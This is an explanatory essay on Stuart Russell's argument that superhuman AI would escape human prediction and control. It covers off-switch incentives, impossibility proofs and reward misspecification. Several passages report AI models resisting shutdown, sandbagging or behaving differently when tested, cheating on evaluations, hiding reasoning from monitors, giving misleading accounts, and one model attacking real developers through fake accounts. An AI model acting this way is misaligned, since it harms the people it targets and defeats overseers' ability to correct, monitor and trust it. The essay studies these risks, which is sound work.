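# Stuart Russell's argument that superhuman AI would escape human prediction and control

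## What Russell claims and where he has said it

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote the standard university textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which studies how to keep advanced AI beneficial and under human control. Since the mid-2010s he has argued in essays, a book, lectures and testimony that people could not predict or control machines far more capable than themselves if engineers keep designing AI the way they do now.

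Russell's warning is conditional. He does not oppose AI, and he has compared himself to an engineer who keeps nuclear reactors from exploding, whom nobody would call a sceptic about nuclear power. He also does not think that superhuman AI must end badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), see no way to make a machine both superintelligent and safe, but Russell told Whitworth "I think it can be done" in a December 2025 newspaper interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He added that the path is long and narrow and that the industry is not on it.

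### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches humans across nearly all tasks that need thought. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Instead of AGI, Russell often writes "general-purpose AI", which *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans perform well. He doubts that machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale, since a search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, while the reverse is true of a chess program. So he doesn't expect AI to overtake people at a single moment. He thinks that by the time a system is general, it will already be far ahead of humans in many areas, because computers have such large advantages in speed, memory and data intake. On this view, superhuman AI could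 follow soon after AGI.

An objective is the goal or score that developers build or train a system to achieve. A system can rarely predict the results of its actions with certainty, so it has to compare them by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a navigation system's objective is to save time. The motorway saves 20 minutes nine times in ten and loses 60 minutes the tenth time, so its expected value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 12 minutes saved. A back road always saves 10 minutes, so the system picks the motorway. If the passenger is terrified of motorways, that doesn't affect the calculation unless somebody has included it. This is a small case of misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what people want.

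Russell calls this way of building machines the standard model. People supply a fixed objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. In reinforcement learning, for example, engineers write a reward function (a rule that gives the machine points), and the machine learns whatever behaviour earns the highest expected total, with later points usually counting for less. Russell points out that other fields also optimise fixed objectives. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise utility.

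### The argument in five steps

Put together from his writings and interviews, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability greatly at nearly all tasks that need thought.
2. People could not then foresee what such machines would do.
3. Machines with fixed objectives would resist correction, because a machine that someone has switched off or redirected no longer achieves its objective.
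4. Greater ability brings power over the physical world, and so over people.
5. Humanity could therefore lose control of the machines (that is, no longer be able to correct, stop or replace them) or die out, unless designers give up the fixed objective.

Russell has not defended these claims equally well, or in the same places.

Russell's argument that superhuman machines are possible mostly shifts the burden of proof to those who deny it. The brain is an arrangement of atoms, and he asks what evidence there could be that no other arrangement does better. The question appears in *If We Succeed* and, nearly word for word, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. There he replies to AI researchers who call superhuman AI impossible. He finds it odd that a field would defend itself by promising never to reach its own goal. He also describes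 an economic motive for building general-purpose AI. If it raised everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra $674 trillion a year has a present value of about $13.5 quadrillion. Sums that large make companies and states unlikely to lose interest, but they do not show that anyone will succeed, and Russell does not claim they do.

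Russell's claim about prediction is the one he has argued least in print. *If We Succeed* contains no separate argument for it and calls only the timing of research breakthroughs unpredictable. His 2016 Scientific American essay, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, describes a "global chess match" against superintelligent machines with the real world as the board, but does not argue that the machines would be unpredictable. He comes closest to giving a reason in an October 2026 interview, which InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian. There he says a laboratory robot that can only roll to the lift and greet a visitor is easy to predict because it can do so few things. Problems begin, he says, when the range of possible actions widens and the machine leaves the laboratory. This point is more about breadth of action than superior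 intelligence, and it would also apply to a fairly unintelligent machine with enough access.

Russell has argued most carefully for the claim that a superhuman AI would resist correction. His stock example in the 2016 essay is a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. Although nobody gives it a goal of surviving, it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or malicious, and Russell calls the Hollywood version, in which machines spontaneously turn evil, "just silly". *If We Succeed* repeats the point in more general terms, arguing that machines may take pre-emptive steps to ensure that they achieve the fixed objectives people have given them.

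Russell argues from the human case that intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species, and that gorillas have suffered for it. People who build machines more intelligent than themselves therefore face the problem of keeping power over them forever. *If We Succeed* defines power, within the standard model, as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. By this definition, a machine that is better at achieving its objectives against opposition is more or less automatically more powerful, but the definition doesn't explain how a program on a server could affect the physical world. Russell has given concrete examples in interviews with journalists. He told Whitworth that they could include an attack on financial markets, the collapse of communication systems, a war that begins with manipulated opinion and a small engineered pandemic, and suggested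 that a superintelligent system might draw the heat out of the atmosphere. He offered these as sketches, and the arguments in his essays don't depend on them.

Russell has also varied the strength of his conclusion. In 2016 he said people "could face" a contest with determined machines if they were not careful. By 2022 he wrote that the standard model makes it "almost inevitable" that machines will take control, and that a highly competent machine combined with people who specify their wishes imperfectly is enough to assure catastrophe. Both claims depend on how the machines are designed. The "unless" in the last step of the argument refers to his alternative design, in which machines start out unsure what people want and learn it from human behaviour.

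Russell's discussion of extinction figures comes from interviews and court testimony. He told Whitworth that if society tolerates a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction would lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and that AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". He did not explain the calculation, but it works if the 10 percent risk that Whitworth attributes to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is spread evenly over a century, giving one in a thousand per year. Russell can defend the safety standard, which is his own, but the multiple is only as reliable as the 10 percent figure, which is an executive's guess. He was more careful in pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.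 He said he did not know where the widely quoted estimates came from and that it was very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

### From the textbook to the interviews

The first edition of the textbook, from the mid-1990s, closed by asking what happens if AI research succeeds. Russell has since recalled that the question did not trouble him much then. Systems that could pose any risk seemed very far off, and he assumed that researchers would find ways to prevent the dangers as they emerged. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. He concluded that the field still had no roadmap to AGI, but he could see how one might take shape.

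Russell's June 2016 essay in Scientific American already contains most of the argument. He opens with the gorillas and quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. He also explains why two simple safeguards may not work. Sealing the machine behind a firewall and only asking it questions will probably fail, he says, because nobody has yet built a firewall that keeps out ordinary humans. Switching it off will fail if the machine is intelligent enough to anticipate the attempt. He then gives three design principles and guesses, optimistically, that the problem is "feasible but not easy".

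*Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control* (2019) turned the essay into a book. It named the gorilla problem and restated the principles in terms of human preferences rather than human values, the term used in the 2016 version. Russell also answers his critics at length in the book. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the principles in three lines: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, the machine is at first uncertain what those are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (January 2020) summed up his case against the old design, which is that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function, or even know what they all are.

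Russell presented the argument to a general audience in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual radio series, under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. The first and last of the four lectures dealt with control, and the middle two with weapons and work. *If We Succeed*, published in spring 2022, is the most compact of his full statements and adds a danger that does not depend on misalignment. Even if machines did exactly what people asked, people might gradually hand over the running of their civilisation and become too feeble to take it back, as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Russell admits that better design alone cannot prevent this, or stop a malicious person from deliberately deploying a badly designed system.

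Chatbots fit the standard model awkwardly. In *If We Succeed* the dangerous objective is one that people have put into the machine. Developers train a language model such as ChatGPT to predict the next word, but it is hard to tell what other objectives it may have acquired along the way. "We don't know if they reason," Russell told CNN (2023) in May of that year, adding that nobody knew whether the models had learned internal goals of their own or what those might be. In July he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate, where he repeated Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. His 2022 argument concerned objectives that people had written down badly, and by 2023 he had extended it somewhat to objectives that a machine might have without anyone writing them down.

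In the December 2025 testimony, Russell added experimental evidence to the coffee robot argument. He said there was qualitative evidence that current systems value their own existence above that of human beings and would let people die to avoid being switched off. PC Gamer suggests he was referring partly to tests by the AI company Anthropic. If these results hold up, they would bear directly on the claim that AI would resist being switched off. They are a different kind of support from a thought experiment, and they could be wrong about particular models without undermining the general reasoning, and vice versa.

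The interviews of 2026 are mostly about politics. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported Russell's February warning that the race between companies could risk human extinction. Around the same time, at an AI summit in India, Russell said that nearly all the leading chief executives admit to enormous risk and that some privately wish they could stop. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reported that one of them regards a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. These stories help explain why companies might build a system they think is dangerous, but they are weak evidence that the system would be dangerous, since they only report that other people are worried too.

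In September Russell criticized a proposal by one of those executives, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on risk could keep up. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), Russell replied in the Guardian that this gets the order wrong. He drew a comparison with new aircraft, which fly only after they have passed their tests and a government has certified them, even if that takes more than a year.

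The Information interviewed Russell for its October article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, after OpenAI had scrapped a model, planned for release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. According to InternetUA's summary, Russell said that a machine perfectly aligned with people, one that knows exactly what they want, was unattainable. He said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because it suggests a job that engineers finish once before leaving the system to run on its own. Since at least 2016, his argument has assumed that human wishes cannot be written down completely, which is why he wants machines that stay uncertain about them. Although the headline sounds as if he had given up, he still called for certified systems in the interview.

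### When he thinks it will happen

Russell has been cautious about dates, and his guesses have not proved especially accurate. In 2016 he thought there were "probably decades" in which to plan. In 2022 he denied that general-purpose AI was close, and he quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had said in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years. He also thought the field would probably return within a decade from pure deep learning (training large neural networks on huge amounts of data) to systems built on logic and probability. He admitted that this view was far from universal, and the field has not made that change so far.

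In December 2025 he told Whitworth that chatbots built on large language models "may have reached pretty much the plateau", because developers had used up the high-quality text. He put the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst at 75 percent. The following month he explained that his gut feeling was a 25 percent chance of the necessary breakthroughs coming before investors lost patience. Without them, he said, revenue from existing abilities would not justify the spending. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February podcast, gives his technical reason. Russell argues that neural networks are circuits and that programs can express far more than circuits can, so a machine may need billions of examples to learn what a person picks up from four or five. He did not think that putting more computing power into step-by-step reasoning would close the gap. The Diary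 Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast from December 2025, has the year 2030 in its title and publicity, but his remarks to Whitworth that month give no date.

Measurements have not shown the plateau. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has since kept rising, at a faster pace than before. Most of the tasks are in software, so the result does not settle whether the same methods lead to AGI, but it is strong evidence against a general stall in late 2025. The bet on the bubble depends on profits instead, and models can improve quickly while their makers still fail to earn back trillions of dollars.

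Russell may also have changed his view. According to AInauten's *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?*, a short digest of his June 2026 Guardian article, he pointed to early signs that AI systems could find ways to improve their own capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with a plateau, though it would fit the breakthroughs to which he had given a one-in-four chance.

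None of the five steps depends on a date. They describe what would follow if machines of a certain ability pursued fixed objectives, so a wrong guess about when such machines will arrive would not refute them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. When to begin depends on how long the remedy takes as well as on when the danger arrives, and he thinks the remedy means rebuilding much of AI on a new foundation. This is also why he could tell Whitworth that he hoped a burst bubble would bring "a decade of respite" while still expecting AGI eventually.

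The timing of superhuman AI matters somewhat to Russell's argument. His warning applies only if engineers still give machines fixed objectives, and the longer superhuman AI takes, the harder it is to predict how they will build it. If it arrives soon, the first systems will probably descend from today's language models, but Russell said in 2023 that nobody knows what goals, if any, those models have.

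## Why the actions of a more capable machine are hard to predict

Russell has mostly left others to argue that people could not foresee what superhuman AI would do. They usually start with contests between unequal players, where an onlooker can be nearly certain who will win but have little idea how.

### Knowing the winner but not the moves

Chess players can put a number on their confidence in the winner. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. When one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

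expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the players have equal ratings, d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and with a lead of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games with an 800-point gap, the weaker player should score about one point.

The formula uses no information about the moves, which are much harder to predict. If the stronger player makes 40 moves in a game and an onlooker has a 90 percent chance of guessing each one correctly, which would be remarkably good, the chance of guessing them all is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent. At 50 percent per move, the chance falls to about one in a trillion.

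A chess game is hard to predict partly because of its length, and nobody could write out even a game between two beginners in advance. But a player's superior skill also limits how well a weaker player can predict their moves. Anyone who could name the stronger player's move in every position could play those moves and be just as strong. A weaker player must therefore get some of the moves wrong, including some that affect the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies this argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had to give up foreseeing its exact moves in order to build a program that played better than they did. They still knew that it would try to win, because they understood the criterion it used to choose moves.

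Vingean uncertainty is an observer's state of mind about an intelligence far greater than a human one. The more capable the observer thinks the intelligence is, the less sure they are of its exact actions and the surer they are of where those actions will lead. The term appears on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the entries on AI. It honours Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who once tried to write about such a mind. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

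Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a passenger who can predict that a friend will drive them to the airport without knowing which turns the friend will take. The passenger would be just as confident of arriving if the friend lived in another part of the city and every turn were different.

A forecast of the result need not be built up from forecasts of the moves, as an example from Arbital shows. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves in every position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. In any given position the observer expects the same moves from both programs, with the same probabilities, but would bet on Deep Blue to win and on RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer gave a 2 percent chance, the move is probably good for a reason the observer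 missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer's forecasts of the moves and the result would agree only with unlimited computing power, which no real observer has, to work out every continuation.

This unpredictability makes it hard to supervise a machine by approving its actions one at a time. A supervisor who blocks every action they don't understand will block many of the best ones, and the machine will be no better than the supervisor. But allowing those actions means trusting that the machine has the right objective.

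In chess that trust is easy, because everybody knows that the program is trying to win. The passenger also knows where the car is going. Russell's argument is about machines whose objective is wrong or unknown. If people know that a machine's objective differs from theirs, its greater ability makes them more confident of an outcome they don't want. If they don't know its objective, they can predict neither the moves nor the result. According to Arbital, people would not be helpless even then. An engineer who found a well-designed alien machine could recognise that its cables carried power without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, an observer might guess some of the means a machine would use without knowing its ends, which is how Russell can predict that a coffee robot would resist being switched off.

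Elo forecasts also depend on a record of past games, which can quickly go out of date. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, gives the example of Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best, so a forecaster relying on the previous year's ratings would have picked the wrong winner. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned without any human games, took three days to go from knowing nothing to playing better than any human.

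How hard a machine is to predict depends on what it can do as well as how clever it is. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program, who can't imagine everything it might do on the board but knows it won't knock the board over. This fits Russell's remark about the laboratory robot. The problem disappears in very small closed worlds such as noughts and crosses, where a child who has worked out the game can hold any machine to a draw, because perfect play is already known and superhuman play is impossible. A machine with access to the internet, money and other people's computers can do far more than either the chess program or the robot, so its actions are harder to predict.

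### What the impossibility proofs prove

Some researchers have tried to turn these intuitions into proofs. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives a short one in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He calls a system unpredictable if people cannot precisely and consistently predict which specific actions it will take to reach its objectives, even when they know those objectives. He argues that if a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so he concludes that no person could accurately predict all its decisions.

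This extends the Deep Blue argument from chess to everything, and it proves about as much. It shows that a person can't predict every decision, but as far as the argument goes, someone could still predict most of them, or predict that none will involve, for example, launching a missile. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that being able to predict a machine's decisions implies being equally intelligent only if the predictor works without the aid of a machine. If a chess program contains no randomness, anyone with a second copy can run it on the same position and see the next move without understanding chess. The same method works in principle for an AI system, but in practice the copy needs the same inputs as the original. For a machine that acts in the world, those inputs include people's reactions, which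 haven't happened yet.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used a different argument, based on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, such as one that starts at zero, keeps adding 1 and stops only when the total is negative. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish.

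The proof assumes that there is a checker that can always tell whether a program will finish on a given input, and derives a contradiction. A programmer could use this checker to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. If the result is "it finishes", Contrary runs forever, and if the result is "it runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore runs forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can be right about every program.

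Alfonseca and colleagues asked whether a checker could read any program and its input and always correctly determine whether running it would harm people. For any harmless program, one can write a longer program that runs it and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. The longer program causes harm exactly when the original one finishes. A perfect checker would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. They used similar reasoning to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is superintelligent.

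The mathematics is sound, but the proof doesn't depend on how intelligent a program is. The program that does harm after another one finishes could be only ten lines long. The same proof shows that no checker can decide for every program whether it will ever print the word "hello", yet programmers still write programs that they know will print it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that superhuman AI would be any harder to control than a simple machine such as a washing machine.

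The halting problem fails as a reason in both cases because nobody has to run arbitrary programs. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong, but engineers can drop the requirement that it always answers. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that users want to run inside its core. A verifier tries to establish that each program will finish and stay within its permitted memory, and Linux refuses to load any program that the verifier can't approve. The verifier rejects some harmless programs, and the halting problem guarantees that any checker of this kind must sometimes either do so or never answer. But rejecting a harmless program is safer than running a harmful one.

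Alfonseca and colleagues can reply that a superintelligent machine, as they conceive it, is general enough to run any program, including ones it finds or writes after the inspection. Restricting it to programs that somebody can check would take away some of that generality, but the theorem doesn't show whether the machine would lose very little of its usefulness or a great deal.

Another objection to their argument, that real computers have finite memory, holds only in principle. A finite machine must eventually either stop or return to a state it has already been in, so one could settle whether it halts by running it until one of these happens. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, which makes this check impractical for a large AI system.

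### How a machine could be unpredictable and still have provable properties

Russell thinks that people could not predict what superhuman AI would do, and also that researchers should aim for AI that is provably beneficial. These views look hard to reconcile, because vouching for an AI's behaviour seems to require predicting it.

A programmer can prove that a chess program will obey a rule without being able to predict its moves. Suppose the program's last step before moving is to compare the chosen move with a list of all legal moves and discard it if it isn't there. The programmer can prove that the program will never make an illegal move, even with no idea what it will play on move 23. The proof only has to cover the few lines of code that make the list and do the comparison, not the millions of calculations that select the move. If somebody replaces the search with one rated 800 points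 higher, the proof still holds, even though the program's moves become harder to predict.

The theorem has the form "for every position, the move has property P", and one can prove it without listing the positions or the moves. Arbital describes the same situation for a machine that designs its own successor. The machine has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, what internal state it will be in or what it will do, so it has to rely on more general reasoning about how the successor chooses.

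People already use proofs like this. In *If We Succeed*, Russell notes that engineers routinely verify chip designs before production, and verify software and security protocols before high-stakes use. He also mentions special-purpose planning systems for logistics, construction and manufacturing that produce large, provably correct plans. People can know that such a plan will reach its goal without foreseeing the plan, if the system's description of the warehouse or building site is accurate.

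In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, did exactly what its specification required. They had to assume, among other things, that the hardware worked properly. A proof about a program always relies on a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and the real world can differ from that description.

Legality in chess is unusually easy to prove because it depends only on the position and the move, and the rules define it completely. Whether an action is beneficial depends on how it later affects people, whose wishes nobody has written down. A proof that a machine is beneficial would need some description of human preferences and of how the machine learns about them, and would hold only as far as that description was accurate. Russell's proposed design tries to provide such a description. Whether or not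 it succeeds, being unable to predict a machine's moves doesn't by itself rule out a proof that the machine is beneficial.

It is nearly true by definition that people could not foresee each action of a superhuman machine. This need not be dangerous, just as a passenger can expect to reach the airport without foreseeing each turn the driver will take. Russell needs the stronger claim that people could not tell whether the outcome would be acceptable. That would be true only if they lacked both a proof and good evidence about what the machine was pursuing.

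### Whether tests predict behaviour

Nobody has a proof of this kind for the large language models in use today. Developers test the models before release and hope that the results of these brief tests carry over to much longer real use. This has become harder to rely on because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, a report for policymakers, O'Brien describes two ways a model might exploit this awareness. It can do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, or it can appear safer and more cooperative than it is. According to O'Brien, the companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the testing organisation Apollo Research have all shown that leading models can very reliably tell tests from real use,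 and that some of them reason about how to respond strategically.

In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, set out reasons to expect that people would find it harder to oversee AI. In its tests of new models, it has since tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch a model doing something undesirable. The monitor is often a second language model, which reads the first one's actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI published its latest findings on 2 December 2026 in a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), and a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). Taylor and colleagues found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

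In 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers) that the evaluator was reading that text.

The 96 percent figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96 percent of runs, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and carry on as before. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used a measure that comes closer to behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a second system scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a definite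 choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures shouldn't be subtracted from each other.

According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the safety of its models. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior.

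Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5 percent of real cases, recognises 96 percent of tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers would see the dangerous behaviour in only 0.2 percent of their runs (0.04 × 5). If recognising a test only halved the dangerous behaviour, they would see it in 2.6 percent of runs, which is too low but still a clear warning. AISI's figure doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

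Some evidence supports the milder case. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Sonnet 5, it found that the model's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. The company still thought the trend deserved close attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of the company's safety case, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

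Evaluation awareness can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. It targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code.

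Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation as a simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. Asking a model what it thinks is harmful is therefore not a reliable way to predict what it will do. Testers also can't assume that a model behaves at its best when it thinks it is in a test.

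Newer models have behaved better in such situations, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be more aware that they are being tested. The two explanations lead to different predictions about how the models will behave in real use, and better scores on the same tests can't show which is correct. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also acknowledged greater uncertainty in the documents it published with its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

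Tests of ability can also mislead, because a model that finds a loophole in a hard task can look as if it has solved the task, and testers then credit it with a skill it may not have. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

If tests are unreliable, developers can instead read a model's chain of thought while it works, but this is getting harder too. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests had got beyond problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down has less need to produce anything a monitor could read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified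 content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models hide their reasoning unprompted.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become even harder to monitor. OpenAI says that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, and that the company didn't intend this. Mills also cites a researcher who investigated a break-in by an OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The researcher concluded that AI agents now produce so much activity that people can't realistically monitor it without using more AI. The volume would make monitoring difficult even if every action were easy to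 understand.

### What people have forecast well

Some things about AI have been surprisingly easy to predict. The clearest example is how a language model's errors fall as its developers use more computing power to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how its researchers fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

to the results of much smaller models. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is the computing power used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c, the part of the error that no amount of computing removes. None of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve still predicted its final loss accurately. From models with up to a thousandth of the computing power, the researchers also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems.

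The same report mentions an exception to the pattern, a test of whether models can judge a bet by its expected value when the result suggests the opposite answer. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones because the result misled them. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who had extrapolated from the earlier models would have been badly wrong.

METR's time horizons have also been partly predictable. In March 2025, METR estimated that these had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend would have correctly predicted continued exponential growth but underestimated its speed.

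Like Elo ratings, these forecasts predict how capable a model will be but not what it will do with that ability. Behaviour has varied much less regularly than capability from one model to the next. In tests of whether models would continue an act of sabotage, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also much more likely to give misleading accounts that didn't match its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to share these tendencies. AISI added that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models' awareness of being tested limited what it could conclude.

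Developers nevertheless have to extrapolate from one model to the next, since a new model has no history of its own. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues, partly from experience with its earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. That inference is reasonable as long as each model is a modest step beyond the last, but Anthropic acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The first superhuman AI could be a much larger step than any on which Anthropic bases its confidence.

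## Why a fixed objective can set a machine against correction

Engineers who write a machine's objective themselves know what it pursues, but they can still get a result nobody wanted. Russell calls this the King Midas problem. In the Greek story, Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. He got exactly what he asked for, but his wish left out things he took for granted, such as being able to eat.

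In the standard model, people give a machine its objective by writing a reward function, but they can't list everything they care about, and they notice some of it only once it has gone. Russell's examples include a machine that repairs the oceans but damages the air, and social media, where he thinks the damage has already happened. Companies gave their recommendation algorithms the objective of getting more clicks, which left out the effects on users. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Russell writes that the algorithms learned to get more clicks by manipulating people's preferences, with disastrous consequences for democracy. Researchers disagree about how large the political effects have been.

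### What a stronger optimiser gives up

Leaving something out of an objective is often harmless. A navigation system's objective doesn't mention the passenger's hat, but the trip normally doesn't damage it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, working at the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, derived conditions under which an omission is certain to do harm.

In their model, people care about L features of the world, and more of each is always better. The machine's objective includes only a smaller number, J, of these features. Resources are limited, so beyond some point nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. The machine raises its score as far as it can, and nobody changes the objective in the meantime.

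Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and the total value is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping A² + B² + C² + D² at 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B.

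Suppose that A and B start at 1, that C and D start at 7, and that none of them can fall below 0. If the system shifts attention evenly from C and D to A and B, it passes through these stages:

| Stage | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | System's score (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

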